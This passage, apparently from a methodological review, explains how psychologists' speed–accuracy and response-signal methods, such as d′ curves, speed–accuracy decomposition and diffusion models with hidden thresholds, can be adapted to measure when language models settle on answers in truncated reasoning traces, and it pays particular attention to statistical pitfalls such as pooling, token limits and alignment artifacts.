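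A hierarchical Bayesian model fits everyone at once, assuming that parameters vary from person to person around a population average, which it estimates at the same time. Someone whose answers are erratic therefore gets estimates closer to that average and has less influence on the result. The model gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, and this range is wide for an intercept that the data hardly constrain.

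Pankratz and colleagues used a hierarchical model in their recovery test, and it still failed to recover the rate and intercept. Better statistics can't make up for missing early data. The researchers suspect that least squares has the same weakness and recommend the same test for it. Anyone planning a truncation experiment can run this test beforehand by simulating answers from two curves with a known difference, using the planned cuts and number of questions, and checking whether the fit recovers that difference.

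Calculating d′ also hides differences between individual questions, because it combines many answers into one score. Pankratz and colleagues could therefore let the curve vary between people but not between sentences. This is a bigger problem for a language model, since the experiment typically has one model and hundreds of questions that differ greatly in difficulty. Fitting a hierarchical model to the individual right and wrong answers would avoid it. Each question, rather than each person, would have its own intercept, rate and asymptote, varying around an average. Several traces per question would show how much of the variation comes from the particular attempt.

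### Pooling answers and curves that fall

Pooling people's answers can lower d′ even when nobody performs badly. Suppose one person has 90% hits and 50% false alarms, and another has 50% and 10%. Each has a d′ of 1.28, but pooling their answers gives 70% hits and 30% false alarms, for a d′ of 1.05. The same thing would happen if a researcher combined answers from two elicitation suffixes, one that encouraged the model to say "yes" and one that encouraged it to say "no". It is safer to calculate d′ for each suffix first.

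Pooling also changes the shape of the curve. If half the questions have an intercept at token 200 and half at token 1,000, the pooled curve rises above chance after token 200, flattens, and rises again after token 1,000. A single exponential curve fitted to those points would have an early intercept and a slow rate, which describes neither half. Averaging can turn sudden changes in individual traces into a smooth rise.

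Some human curves rise and then fall. In *Retrieval Dynamics of Recognition and Frequency Judgments*, Hintzman and Curran (1994) had people study words and later reject very similar ones, such as FROGS after they had studied FROG. False alarms to the similar words increased until about 700 milliseconds and then declined. They proposed that familiarity becomes available early, making FROGS seem studied, and that people later recall FROG and correct themselves.

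When Rotello and Heit reanalysed these data in 1999 with a close relative of d′, performance rose steadily with no turn. In another experiment, they found that the raw scores levelled off, while the corrected scores peaked and then fell. A turn in one score may therefore partly reflect a change in how willing people are to say "yes". However, the *Annotated diffusion model papers list* identifies two 1989 memory studies, by Gronlund and Ratcliff and by Ratcliff and McKoon, as having non-monotonic time courses, in which performance changed direction.

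The standard equation can't describe a fall in performance, and with a positive asymptote it can't go below zero. A language model's performance could easily do either. On a trick question, the obvious wrong answer may come first, so that early forced answers do worse than chance until the reasoning identifies the catch. On other questions, a model may find the right answer and then switch to a wrong one, as Mo and colleagues saw in a few traces. A researcher should plot the raw points before fitting a curve. If performance falls or starts below chance, a two-stage curve, in which new information changes the asymptote, would be more suitable.

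### Adapting the curve to language models

The truncation studies described so far summarise their results with areas, settling points or average accuracies. Researchers could instead fit the psychologists' equation to the same forced answers, but the method would need several changes.

One concerns the start of the curve. The equation begins at zero, but a model may do much better than chance before it writes any reasoning. Fitting the standard curve to such data would push the intercept below zero tokens. Adding a starting level *d*₀ avoids this:

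$$d'(t) = d_0 + (\lambda - d_0)\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta$$

Before δ, d′ stays at *d*₀. The intercept δ now marks only the point where the written reasoning begins to improve on the answer the model could give from the question alone. A cut at zero tokens measures *d*₀ directly, so including *d*₀ makes the fit only a little harder.

Multiple-choice questions have no single false-alarm rate. If a model compares *m* options and picks the one with the strongest evidence, signal detection theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

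$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where ϕ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the proportion of it below *x*. The formula adds up the chances that the correct option has strength *x* and all the others have less. With four options, 55% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and 82% to about 2.0. On yes-or-no questions, an unbiased 55% would give a d′ of only 0.25. The conversion assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting and that the model doesn't favour a particular letter. Shuffling the options takes care of the letters, but one especially plausible wrong option can still distort the result.

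A simpler correction for guessing is (*p* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*), where *p* is the proportion correct. It assumes that the model either can identify the answer or picks at random from all *m* options. A model that rules out two wrong options on every four-option question and picks at random between the other two will be right 50% of the time. The correction gives 33%, as if the model could identify a third of the answers and guessed among all four options on the rest. It therefore leaves out partial information, which is often what the researcher is looking for.

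The researcher could also end the truncated trace with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the answer B?", where the proposed answer is correct half the time. This produces real hits and false alarms. But it also gives the model a candidate to check, which is often easier than finding an answer, so the curve may rise earlier than it would for the original question.

A random guess at an open-ended answer is almost never right, so the researcher can plot accuracy and fit the same exponential without correcting for guessing. The fit should use the counts of right and wrong answers at each cut, because accuracy varies less by chance near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Some default answers, such as 0, 1 and 2, are still right more often than random guesses because they are common in mathematics. Accuracy at the zero-token cut and with a trace borrowed from another question shows how often this happens.

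Open-ended answers also make the intercept later, because an incomplete calculation is usually scored as wrong. In the television problem that Lanham and colleagues used, the answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. Before multiplying, a model might rule out answers of 24% or more. If the other options were 40%, 54% and 80%, that would be enough to choose correctly, but an open-ended answer would probably still be wrong. The same trace would then have an earlier intercept with multiple-choice answers than with open-ended ones. A late intercept can also come from a small sample. If true accuracy at some cut is 1%, a set of 100 questions has a 37% chance of yielding no correct answers.

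### Accuracy or agreement with the final answer

Psychologists plot accuracy because they have no other standard to compare responses against. A researcher with a saved trace can instead plot agreement, the share of current answers that match the trace's final answer. Agreement shows when the model has information about its final answer, whereas accuracy shows when it has information about the correct one.

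Accuracy and agreement with the final answer can diverge a good deal. Suppose that in 100 traces, ten answers change from wrong to right between tokens 500 and 1,000, ten change from right to wrong, and all of these changes last. Accuracy stays the same while agreement rises by 20 percentage points, so a plot of accuracy alone would not show the changes. Accuracy can also level off well below 100% when a model settles on wrong answers, but those answers still count fully towards agreement.

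Agreement reaches 100% at the end of every trace, unless the suffix itself changes the answer. The asymptote is therefore fixed, which leaves one fewer parameter to estimate, but it does not measure the model's accuracy. Chance agreement is harder to define. If a model answers C by default, and C is its final answer to 40% of the questions, its early answers will match its final ones 40% of the time by coincidence, rather than the 25% expected from four options. The researcher can estimate this rate by comparing each current answer with the final answers to other questions, and use it as the floor of the curve.

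Plotting both curves is best. If agreement rises well before accuracy does, the model is moving towards answers that are often wrong. If accuracy is already high but agreement is still rising, the model is probably correcting some answers and making others wrong.

### What the intercept marks

The intercept, where the curve first departs from guessing, marks when useful information first arrives, not when the decision is made. In the worked example, the intercept is at token 200, but most of the improvement comes after token 300. At token 300, d′ is 0.66, which corresponds to 63% correct on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%.

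Even a clear intercept may reflect only a few questions. If a model has worked out the answers to 10% of yes-or-no questions by token 200 and still guesses on the other 90%, its accuracy is 55%, which a large enough experiment will distinguish from chance.

The asymptote doesn't show commitment either. Once the curve is flat, more reasoning doesn't raise average accuracy, but individual answers may still be changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Commitment depends on whether each answer could still change, and a curve of averages doesn't show that. The 63% accuracy at token 300 could come from 100 answers that are each slightly better than a guess, or from 26 finished, correct decisions and 74 guesses, half of them correct.

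## Separating finished decisions from unfinished ones

At any lag, some decisions are complete and others are not, so a time-course curve averages two groups. Let *F* be the share of decisions that have finished by a given lag, *A*<sub>f</sub> the accuracy of those decisions, and *A*<sub>u</sub> the accuracy of the forced answers in the remaining cases. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = F A_f + (1-F)A_u$$

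An experiment that interrupts every decision measures only *A*. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, more decisions may have finished, or the unfinished ones may have become better informed. Only the second would be evidence of partial information. To find out which happened, the researcher needs *F* and *A*<sub>f</sub> from another source. Psychologists get them from uninterrupted trials.

### A race between deciding and guessing

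In *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, Meyer, Irwin and colleagues (1988) introduced speed–accuracy decomposition, a method for separating finished decisions from unfinished ones. The method uses the titration procedure, which mixes regular trials and signal trials. People answer when they are ready on regular trials, while a tone may interrupt them on signal trials.

Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), in *Modern Mental Chronometry*, describe the model behind the method as a race. On every trial, a normal process evaluates the stimulus and triggers a response when it finishes. On signal trials, the tone starts a second process, which produces a guess from whatever information the normal process has gathered so far. The process that finishes first produces the response.

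Let *t*<sub>n</sub> and *t*<sub>g</sub> be the times at which the normal process and the guess finish, both counted from the appearance of the stimulus. The response time on a signal trial, *t*<sub>s</sub>, is the earlier of the two. It is later than some moment *C* only if both processes are still running at *C*. If their finishing times are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(t_s > C) = P(t_n > C)\,P(t_g > C)$$

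Only the normal process runs on regular trials, so the response times there, *t*<sub>r</sub>, have the same distribution as *t*<sub>n</sub>. Putting *t*<sub>r</sub> in place of *t*<sub>n</sub> and rearranging gives the first equation of the method:

$$P(t_g \le C) = \frac{P(t_s \le C) - P(t_r \le C)}{1 - P(t_r \le C)}$$

Suppose people respond within 400 milliseconds on 30% of regular trials and on 65% of trials with a particular signal. The probability that the guess is ready by 400 milliseconds would then be (0.65 − 0.30)/0.70, or 0.50. Repeating the calculation for other values of *C* gives the whole distribution of guess times.

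With both distributions, the researcher can work out *W*, the share of signal trials on which the normal process wins. The regular trials also show how accurate normal responses are when they are fast enough to win, *A*<sub>n</sub>. A correct response on a signal trial comes either from a normal process that won or from a guess that won, so the accuracy of the guesses is

$$A_g = \frac{P_s(\text{correct}) - W A_n}{1 - W}$$

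If the normal process wins on 30% of trials and is right on 95% of those, it supplies correct responses on 28.5% of all trials. If overall accuracy is 74%, guesses must supply correct responses on another 45.5% of all trials. Guesses occur on 70% of trials, so they are 65% accurate, which is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance on a two-choice task.

The estimate becomes less reliable as the lag grows, because the researcher divides by the share of guesses, which shrinks with lag. When the normal process wins 80% of the time, an error of one percentage point in overall accuracy becomes an error of five points in *A*<sub>g</sub>.

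### Two experiments with words

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to lexical decisions, in which people judge whether strings of letters are words. In one experiment, people saw a single string such as MAID or BROP. The tone came after one of six delays, whose averages ranged from 100 to 275 milliseconds. On regular trials, people were right about 95% of the time. The estimated accuracy of their guesses rose steadily with the delay and reached nearly 85% at the longest one. Finished decisions therefore could not explain the whole rise in accuracy, because people who had not finished already knew a good deal about the answer.

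In the other experiment, people judged whether two strings had the same status, as in MAID–ROCK (two words) and BROP–MISK (two non-words), or different status, as in COAT–WASK. The five delays averaged 150, 425, 475, 525 and 575 milliseconds. At the shortest delay, guesses were only 52.9% accurate, although they came at about the same time as the fastest regular responses, which were highly accurate. At the longer delays, guess accuracy levelled off at about 68%, compared with about 93% on regular trials.

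Meyer and colleagues took the steady rise in the first experiment as a sign that information builds up gradually, and the plateau in the second as a sign that it arrives in steps, with at least one intermediate stage. They suggested that the second task encourages steps because it involves only binary distinctions, namely whether a string is a word and whether the two strings match.

The timing of the tones weakens the evidence for a step. No tone came between 150 and 425 milliseconds, and the four later delays spanned only 150 milliseconds. Accuracy could have climbed gradually during the gap and reached its plateau before the next tone.

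Guessing at chance doesn't prove that people knew nothing, either. If the four kinds of pair are equally common, someone who knows just that the first string is a word will still be right only 50% of the time about whether the pair matches. The same is true of a language model that has worked out only one of the two numbers it needs to compare. *A*<sub>g</sub> measures only the information that helps answer the question being asked.

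### Whether the signal speeds up the decision

The race model assumes that the tone starts a guess without affecting the normal process. If it is right, delaying the tone should delay the guesses without much changing the shape of the distribution of guess times, which should also be similar for words and non-words. Meyer and colleagues could test this part of the model, and both predictions were roughly true in their data.

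Ritske De Jong objected in 1991 that the tone might also speed up the normal process. Some decisions that would have taken longer on a regular trial would then finish just after the tone. The decomposition would count the resulting accurate responses as guesses and show partial information where there was none.

An example shows how large the error could be. Suppose people who have not finished know nothing and guess correctly half the time. Based on the regular trials, the normal process should win on 30% of signal trials, but the tone speeds it up and it wins on 50%. If finished decisions are 95% accurate, overall accuracy is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50, or 72.5%. A researcher who assumes that only 30% had finished would calculate a guess accuracy of (0.725 − 0.285)/0.70, or about 63%. All of the apparent partial information would come from the wrong value of *W*. The orderly guess times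 don't rule this out, because decisions that the tone speeds up would also arrive shortly after it.

Smith, Kounios and Osterhout (1997), in *The Robustness and Applicability of Speed-Accuracy Decomposition*, tested the method on simulated data with a known amount of partial information. The estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the data violated certain assumptions or had unusual patterns. Smith and colleagues still recommend that every study using the method run simulations based on its own data. A researcher worried about De Jong's objection could simulate a signal that speeds up decisions by 20 or 50 milliseconds and measure how much partial information the method finds by mistake.

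### Evidence that drifts towards a threshold

Speed–accuracy decomposition doesn't describe how the normal process works. The diffusion model does. It is the best-known evidence-accumulation model, and Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, review it in detail. The model represents the evidence for one response over the other as a single number *X*, which starts at *z* and moves until it reaches one of two thresholds, at 0 and *a*. Each threshold triggers one of the responses. In a very short time d*t*, the evidence changes by

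$$dX = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

The drift rate *v* is the average change per unit of time, and it is higher when the stimulus is clearer. The second term is random noise, with *s* setting its size. *Individual differences in attention influence perceptual decision making* describes the process as a continuous random walk, in which each tiny time step adds a normally distributed amount. Because of the noise, the same stimulus can lead to a fast response on one trial and a slow or wrong one on the next. Non-decision time is a separate parameter.

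A walk with whole steps behaves in much the same way and is easier to follow. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the model with walks that start midway between the thresholds and move one unit up or down at each step, where the upper threshold is the correct response. The exact averages for their three settings are:

| Chance of a step towards the correct response | Distance between thresholds | Correct decisions | Average number of steps |
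|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 20 | 98% | 48 |
| .55 | 20 | 88% | 76 |
| .55 | 12 | 77% | 32 |

Better evidence makes decisions faster and more accurate, as the first two rows show. Moving the thresholds closer together makes decisions faster but less accurate, which is the speed–accuracy tradeoff. A researcher who has both response times and accuracy can therefore estimate the quality of the evidence separately from the person's caution.

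With the settings in the second row, the walk's finished decisions are 88% correct however long they took. Among unfinished decisions, where the walk is still between the thresholds, the share on the correct side rises for about 30 steps and then stays at about 67%. It stops rising because walks with strong evidence reach a threshold and leave the group, so the ones that remain always have fairly weak evidence.

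A plateau in guess accuracy can therefore come from a process with no intermediate stage. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Roger Ratcliff had obtained an apparent plateau from a diffusion model, though they thought other features of their data might count against that model. The near-chance guesses at their shortest delay are one possible difficulty for it. In the example walk, no decision can finish before step 10, and by then the evidence is already on the correct side about 62% of the time. But a guess relies on evidence from slightly before the response, which could explain some of the gap between 62% and the near-chance accuracy.

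### Hidden thresholds

In a standard response-signal experiment, people have to wait for the signal even if they have already decided. The first diffusion models of this procedure had no thresholds. They assumed that evidence kept accumulating until the signal, and that people then chose the response the evidence favoured.

Ratcliff's 1988 reanalysis of the data from Meyer and colleagues introduced implicit boundaries, according to his laboratory's *Annotated diffusion model papers list*. These are thresholds that people use without any visible sign. If the evidence reaches a threshold before the signal, the decision is finished and the person holds the answer until the signal comes. If the evidence is still between the thresholds at that point, the person either guesses at random or chooses the response that the evidence favours so far.

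*Modeling response signal and response time data* (Ratcliff, 2006) tested the idea on people who judged whether a grid contained more than 50 dots, both with and without a signal. Ratcliff required one set of parameters to fit both kinds of data, which earlier response-signal studies had not attempted. The model without thresholds failed, but the diffusion model with hidden thresholds fitted well. It fitted somewhat better than a rival model with two competing totals of evidence, though not by enough to reject the rival.

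However, the model fit equally well whether Ratcliff assumed that people with unfinished decisions guessed at random or that they used partial information. In the example walk, if half the decisions had finished, overall accuracy would be about 78% with partial information and 69% with random guessing. But small changes in the fitted drift rate and thresholds can presumably make up for much of this difference. Ratcliff's results therefore support a mixture of finished and unfinished decisions, but they don't show that people used partial information when their decisions were unfinished.

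Hidden thresholds also help the diffusion model fit data from tasks in which people respond to one kind of stimulus and do nothing for the other. Ratcliff and McKoon describe a 2007 study by Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea in which the model fitted such data only if the decision to do nothing had its own threshold.

One experiment, however, gave evidence against hidden thresholds. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, seven people watched two overlapping streams of moving dots and reported the direction of the stream that was harder to see while ignoring the other. They had to respond in sync with a click, which came 17 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. The model for these forced responses had no thresholds. Accuracy in the model was the probability that the accumulated evidence favoured the correct direction when accumulation ended. Adding hidden thresholds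 to the model made the fit worse.

The two results may both be right, because the tasks differed. In one task, the dots were visible for the same length of time throughout a block of 60 trials, so people knew roughly how long they had and gained nothing by deciding early. The more visible dots also dominated the evidence at first, so anyone who stopped accumulating evidence early would often have chosen the wrong direction. Ratcliff's task had neither the distracting dots nor such short time limits. Whether people finish before a signal probably depends on the task, so a researcher can't simply assume a hidden threshold.

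### Applying the decomposition to reasoning traces

With a saved trace, the complete version serves as the regular trial and the cut copies as the signal trials. Suppose that 40 of 100 traces have ended by 1,000 tokens and 95% of those have correct answers. If overall accuracy at that lag is 68%, with the finished traces keeping their answers, then

$$A_u = \frac{0.68 - 0.40 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.40} = 0.50$$

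The unfinished traces would give correct forced answers half the time.

A researcher who has the traces doesn't need this calculation, because they can see which 60 are unfinished and score those forced answers directly. This also avoids assuming that two processes race independently. The formula is still useful when a paper gives only the overall accuracy, the share of traces that had ended and the accuracy of those traces.

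An accuracy of 50% on these 60 questions is evidence of partial information only if it is higher than the model's zero-token accuracy on the same questions, which are probably harder than average. If the model gets 50% of all 100 questions right without reasoning but only 35% of these 60, the first 1,000 tokens have raised its accuracy on them by 15 points. Comparing the 50% with the zero-token accuracy on all 100 questions would hide that improvement.

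De Jong's objection takes a different form here, because cutting a copy can't speed up the reasoning that the model has already written. But a model that keeps reasoning after the cut, as some did in the experiments by Koh and colleagues, can finish its decision there, and the researcher would then count a finished decision as an unfinished one. As in De Jong's objection, the researcher would overestimate partial information. Capping the length of the answer limits this bias.

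### The end of a trace is not the end of the decision

On a regular trial, people respond as soon as they have decided, so the response time, minus the time needed to move, shows when the decision ended. Lorup found that a model often keeps writing long after its answer has settled, so the end of the trace shows only that the model had stopped reasoning by then.

The 60 unfinished traces are therefore still a mixture. The model may have decided in 30 of them, where it is right 90% of the time, and barely started in the other 30, where it is right 10% of the time. That gives 30 correct answers, the same total as if the model had partial information about every question and were right half the time. In this respect, a trace that continues after the model has decided resembles a person who has reached a hidden threshold and is waiting for the tone.

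Sorting the traces by their settling points doesn't reliably separate finished decisions from unfinished ones, because a settling point depends on later answers, so a lucky guess can be counted as a decision. Suppose that on 40 yes-or-no questions the model is guessing at token 1,000 and keeps the same guess until it works out the correct answer at token 2,000. About 20 of the guesses will happen to be right. Those traces never change their answer, so their settling points fall before token 1,000, while the other 20 settle at token 2,000. At token 1,000, the "settled" traces would be 100% correct and the "unsettled" ones 0% correct, although the model was guessing in all 40.

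Fitting a diffusion model to the traces would not solve this either. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-stage decisions that take people less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they give reasoning as an example of a multi-stage task. In a trace, the language model may compute one quantity, use it to find a second and then check both, so a single drift rate is unlikely to describe the whole trace.

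Researchers could instead try to end the trace closer to the decision. Brown and colleagues trained a model to stop once its answer had settled, which is roughly what psychologists ask of people on regular trials. But the training may change how the model reaches its decisions, so the results might not apply to the original model.

### How finished traces distort the curve for unfinished ones

Accuracy among the traces still running can fall simply because traces on easy questions end first. Zhou and colleagues prove an identity that separates this effect from changes in the answers.

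Let *c*(*T*) be 1 if the forced answer at token *T* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let τ be the token at which the trace ends, and let *M*(*T*) be the average of *c*(*T*) over traces still running at *T*. For a later token *T*′,

$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{E[c(T') - c(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{answers change}} + \underbrace{E[c(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - E[c(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{traces end}}$$

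The first term measures how much accuracy changed between *T* and *T*′ among the traces that last until *T*′. The second compares the accuracy of those traces at *T* with that of the whole group at *T*. The identity follows from adding and subtracting *E*[*c*(*T*) | τ ≥ *T*′], the accuracy at *T* of the traces that last until *T*′.

Suppose 100 traces are running at token 1,000 and 60 have correct answers. By token 2,000, 40 of them have ended, including 36 of the correct ones. Of the 60 still running, 24 (40%) were correct at token 1,000. Between the two cuts, nine of these traces change from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, so 30 (50%) are correct at token 2,000. The curve for running traces therefore falls from 60% to 50%. The identity splits this 10-point fall into a 20-point loss from traces that ended and a 10-point gain from changed answers.

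Zhou and colleagues applied this to mathematics problems, forcing an answer every 512 tokens. They added up the changes between tokens 2,048 and 4,096, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy of running traces | Due to answers changing | Due to traces ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
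| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The traces that kept going became more accurate in all six models. In five of them, accuracy among the running traces still fell, because the traces that ended, most of which had correct answers, no longer counted toward the average. This fall could easily be mistaken for evidence that long reasoning made the answers worse. The pattern was the same on a harder set of olympiad problems, where the continuing traces' improvement added 7.3 points and the loss of finished traces subtracted 11.7, for a net fall of 4.4 points.

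Each 512-token step in the table includes only the traces that lasted through it, so the total gains don't describe any single group of traces. The 7B model's 20 points, for example, come from four overlapping groups. When Zhou and colleagues followed fixed groups across all the cuts, accuracy was flat or rising. In the last step, accuracy changed by −0.7 points for the 1.5B model and +2.1 for the 7B model, neither distinguishable from zero. The safest reading is that longer reasoning did not make the answers worse on average. Using fresh continuations, they also found that models rarely lose a correct answer by continuing.

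The same problem affects Meyer and colleagues' estimates of guess accuracy. If uncommon words take longer to recognise, the unfinished decisions at 275 milliseconds will include a larger share of uncommon words than those at 100. Guess accuracy could then level off even though people were still gaining information about every word. Psychologists can't apply the identity to such data, because it requires two answers from the same decision.

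### Traces that hit a token limit

Researchers usually limit how much a model can write. A trace that reaches the limit is cut off before the model has finished, and treating it as a finished decision can reverse a study's conclusion.

This nearly happened in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Qwen3-8B had to say whether a user who wanted to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without written reasoning, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of responses, depending on the instructions that came before the question. With reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it recommended walking in 45% to 95%, so reasoning seemed to help.

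But 35 of the responses with reasoning contained no recommendation, and in 31 of them the model had run out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning. The analysis had counted these as responses without the wrong answer. When the model answered again with a limit of 4,096 tokens, no response hit the limit, and the rate of wrong answers returned to 85–100%. Someone found the mistake only by reading the responses with no recommendation.

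Suppose that out of 20 responses, 11 recommend walking, one recommends driving and eight run out of tokens. Dividing the 11 wrong answers by all 20 responses gives a wrong-answer rate of 55%, while dividing by the 12 complete responses gives 92%. The second figure is closer to the rate under the longer limit, but leaving out incomplete responses isn't always safe. If the model needed more reasoning to notice the catch, the incomplete responses would include most of the ones that were going to be right.

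Token limits can also exaggerate the link between long reasoning and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues grouped traces by length and found that accuracy fell by 9.1 points per additional 512 tokens in the 1.5B model and by 8.6 points in the 7B model. Most traces in the longest groups had hit the 4,096-token limit. Among traces that ended on their own, the declines were only 2.4 and 1.1 points, and the 7B model's decline was not distinguishable from zero.

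They also raised the limit for the 1.5B model to 16,384 tokens, which reduced the share of traces that hit it from 44% to 11%. Between tokens 4,096 and 16,384, accuracy among traces still running fell by 28.6 points. The ending of some traces lowered it by 36.5 points, and changes in the answers raised it by 7.9. The gain from changed answers is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +21.8, but there is no sign that answers got worse overall.

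When a trace hits the token limit, the researcher knows only that it would have ended later. Its forced answers are still valid at every cut up to the limit, so it belongs in the accuracy curve. But it has no final answer, so it has no settling point and no measure of agreement. Treating its last forced answer as final can put the decision much too early. Suppose the forced answer is 12 from token 1,500 onwards, but the model would have switched to 15 at token 6,000. A limit of 4,096 tokens would then give a settling point of 1,500.

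Since the researcher has saved the trace, the model can continue from where it stopped, with a higher limit. This takes less computation than generating the whole trace again and keeps the earlier forced answers usable. If some traces still don't end, the researcher can calculate the median settling point twice, once as if those traces had all settled at their last change of answer and once as if they had all settled after the limit. The true median lies between the two.

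## Telling a sudden decision from a gradual one

A model might work towards its answer bit by bit, or it might make almost no progress until one sentence of its reasoning supplies the answer. A gradual build-up gives some warning to anyone who wants to intervene before the decision is final, but a sudden jump gives very little. Averages over many traces can hide jumps, but researchers who look for jumps in single traces can easily find ones that aren't there.

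### How jumps average into a smooth curve

Take five invented traces. In each one, the probability of the final answer is .20 until a single step raises it to .90, where it stays:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | .20 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Trace B | .20 | .20 | .90 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Trace C | .20 | .20 | .20 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
| Trace D | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .90 | .90 |
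| Trace E | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .20 | .90 |
| Average | .20 | .34 | .48 | .62 | .76 | .90 |

The average rises by .14 at every step, although no trace is ever between .20 and .90. Five traces that each climbed steadily from .20 to .90 would have the same average, so collecting more traces or fitting a better curve to the average would not show whether the decisions were sudden or gradual.

At step 3, some of the jumping traces are at .20 and the rest are at .90, while the steady ones would all be at .62. A researcher therefore has to look at individual traces to tell the two kinds apart.

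### Why every trace has a largest step

Every trace has a point where the probability rises most, even one that climbs steadily with a little noise, so finding that point doesn't show that the change there was sudden. *Oops, Wait* (2026) identifies jumps this way. It compares the average probability over the four steps before each point with the average over the four steps after it, and calls the point with the largest difference the "probability jump". The paper reports a sharp jump whenever the model arrives at the correct answer.

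Lining up traces at their largest steps makes the problem worse. Suppose the evidence for an answer changes 20 times, each time by a random amount from the same normal distribution, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 20 changes will average 2.37, and the second largest 1.91. If a researcher shifts the traces so that their largest changes coincide and then averages them, the plot rises by 2.37 at that point and by only 0.40 at a typical other step. The alignment alone makes the rise at that point about six times as large as at a typical other step.

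Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used this kind of plot in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic, made the model answer after each reasoning step, and measured the answer's entropy, which is high when the model is unsure which tokens to write. They then aligned the traces at their sharpest fall in entropy and stretched them to a common length. In the averaged trace, entropy is high and then drops abruptly, and accuracy is below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. They conclude that reasoning shifts suddenly from exploration to confidence.

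They also plot some individual traces, which avoids the problem. The rise in accuracy is better evidence than the fall in entropy, because they did not align the traces by accuracy. But accuracy tends to be higher when entropy is low, so aligning the traces by the fall in entropy would make the rise in accuracy look sharper too.

To detect the shift while a model is still reasoning, Xu and colleagues use a standard method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

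$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ S_{i-1} + \log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\right)$$

Here *H*ᵢ is the entropy at step *i*, and *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the distributions of entropies expected before and after the change. The model stops reasoning when the total reaches a set threshold. Across their tests, this rule reached 63.1% accuracy and saved 11.1% of the tokens, while DEER reached 59.8% accuracy. The rule is useful for stopping, but the total would also reach the threshold if entropy drifted down slowly, so its success is weak evidence that the change was abrupt.

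### Anagrams and sudden solutions

Speed–accuracy decomposition can tell a sudden decision from a gradual one even when guesses are averaged. If a solution arrives all at once, people interrupted before it arrives should guess at chance, however long they have been working, and the average of their guesses should also be at chance. If the solution builds up gradually, their guesses should become more accurate the longer they work before the interruption, as happened when people judged whether strings of letters were words.

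Smith and Kounios (1996), in *Sudden Insight*, applied the method to anagrams because solving them resembles solving problems whose answers seem to appear suddenly. Two experiments showed little or no partial information, whereas earlier studies using the method on other tasks had found some. Kounios and Smith (1995) had reported the same pattern for anagrams in *Speed-accuracy decomposition yields a sudden insight into all-or-none information processing*. So people seem to make some decisions gradually and others all at once, and a general theory has to allow for both.

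De Jong's objection to the method doesn't undermine this result. If the tone speeds up decisions, the method overestimates partial information, but here it found almost none. A bigger limitation is that the method can't detect progress that doesn't yet help with the answer, such as correctly placing two letters of an anagram. The search may therefore be gradual even if the useful information arrives suddenly at the end.

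A researcher could run the same test on a model by checking whether answers forced before the supposed jump are more accurate than zero-token answers to the same questions. The researcher must locate the jump using separate data, such as answers elicited with a different suffix, because if the jump is defined as the moment the answer becomes correct, the answers just before it will be wrong by definition.

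### Steps and ramps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have long argued about the same problem. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, the firing rates of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, gradually rise or fall when averaged over many trials. Researchers commonly interpreted these ramps as evidence accumulating towards a threshold, as in the diffusion model.

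Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that sudden jumps at different times on different trials would produce the same average firing rates as gradual ramps. They fitted two models to the firing of 40 neurons on individual trials. In the ramping model, the firing rate drifts noisily until it reaches an upper limit. In the stepping model, it stays at an undecided level and then jumps up or down at a random moment. The stepping model fit 31 of the 40 neurons better. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials at the inferred jumps, the averages showed clean steps instead of ramps, but they acknowledged that such plots can't rule out ramping.

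In *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps…”*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the comparison was unfair. The stepping model could place its jump anywhere in a trial, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. Trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the monkey probably used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds to decide. The stepping model would therefore fit a short ramp that started at an unpredictable time better than the ramping model would, even though the change was gradual.

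Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex…”* (2016) that they had claimed only that stepping described most of the neurons better than that particular ramping model.

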